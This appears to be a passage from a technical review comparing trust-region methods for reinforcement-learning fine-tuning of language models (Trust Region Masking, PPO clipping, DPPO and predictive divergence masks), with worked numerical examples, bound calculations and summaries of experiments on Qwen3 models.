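Li and colleagues' Trust Region Masking (TRM) discards every response in which the KL divergence between the two policies exceeds a threshold at any token. PPO instead clips the influence of individual tokens, which does not change how far apart the policies are.

Discarding responses does not change that distance either. The error bound requires a small divergence after every possible beginning of a response, but the mask checks only the sampled beginnings and can miss rare violations. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the mask removes nothing when the condition holds everywhere, and that the bound no longer applies when the condition fails. They see the mask as a test of the condition and as protection against harmful updates.

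They also derive a guarantee that does not need this condition. It subtracts three terms from the surrogate gain: the share of discarded responses, an error term for the accepted responses, and D_TV. They recommend accepting more than 70% of responses, but rejecting 30% already makes the penalty at least 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Longer responses are more likely to fail the test. If each token independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of violating the threshold, the mask discards 1% of responses with 100 tokens and 34% of those with 4,096. Li and colleagues propose variants that use averages to reduce this bias against long responses.

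In the experiments, Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter model, was trained on mathematics problems and tested on the AIME25 competition. PPO's clipping increased the mismatch between the two policies and lowered the score. Training stayed stable when the mask limited either the maximum divergence to 0.05 or the average to 0.001. Looser limits of 0.1 and 0.002 failed separately but worked together.

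At these settings, the bounds are far too large to give a useful guarantee. With δ = 0.05 and 4,096 tokens, the T^(3/2) bound is about 2,580, even with each drift capped at 1. An average divergence of 0.001 per token allows a total of 4.1, at which the simple bound also exceeds 1. The mask's success is therefore evidence about training stability, not about the error bound.

### Trust regions based on divergence

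PPO limits the ratio π'(a|s)/μ(a|s) for the sampled token, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2. Qi and colleagues show that this ratio is a poor measure of the distance between policies when the vocabulary is large. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100 and PPO blocks further increases, although only about 0.01 of probability has moved. If another token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.81 and PPO allows the change, although 0.19 of probability has moved.

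Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO) blocks an update when an estimate of the TV distance or KL divergence exceeds a threshold and the update would push the sampled token's ratio further from 1. The simplest estimate of the TV distance is |π'(a|s) − μ(a|s)| for the sampled token, and a more detailed one also tracks the most probable tokens. Both estimates can be lower than the true distance. For example, if the sampled token keeps a probability of 0.2 while two other tokens swap probabilities of 0.7 and 0.1, the simple estimate is zero but the TV distance is 0.6. Keeping these estimates below a threshold therefore does not guarantee that the policies are close.

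Qi and colleagues first trained a small language model on 1,460 mathematics problems it could already sometimes solve, so a stable method should approach a perfect score. Methods without a trust region collapsed as the mismatch grew, even at very low learning rates. DPPO kept the mismatch small and came close to a perfect score.

They also tested which policy to center the trust region on. Training collapsed when they measured divergence from the training program's version of the old policy instead of from μ, the policy that generated the responses. This fits the theory, because the bound contains the distance to the policy that collected the data. In another test, at most 0.5% of the updates caused most of the instability. These updates lowered the probability of a token in a poorly scored response by more than 0.5, and blocking them was enough to stabilize training.

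In five larger experiments with Qwen3 models, DPPO learned faster and more stably than GRPO, a widely used variant of PPO that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. The simple and detailed estimates worked about equally well. DPPO also reached higher rewards than GRPO in two tasks scored by a learned model of human preferences. None of these experiments had a cost limit, so they do not test whether a divergence threshold keeps costs down.

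DPPO still uses the ratio of the sampled token to decide whether an update moves the policy outward. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL*, replace this test with the predicted change in the KL divergence. For an update that raises the probability of token k, its sign is that of

π'(k) − μ(k) + Σ_i π'(i) [μ(i) − π'(i)].

Suppose μ gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and π' gives them 0.7, 0.08 and 0.22. Raising the third token's probability moves its ratio further from 1, so DPPO would block the update if the divergence were above the threshold. But the formula gives 0.02 − 0.127 = −0.107, so the update would reduce the divergence, because it takes most of the added probability from the first token, which π' already chooses more often than μ does.

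Zhou and colleagues report better training across several model sizes and numerical precisions. Their formula covers one token and a very small step, while a real update combines the effects of all tokens in the batch. The divergence at a token can therefore rise even when the formula predicts a fall.
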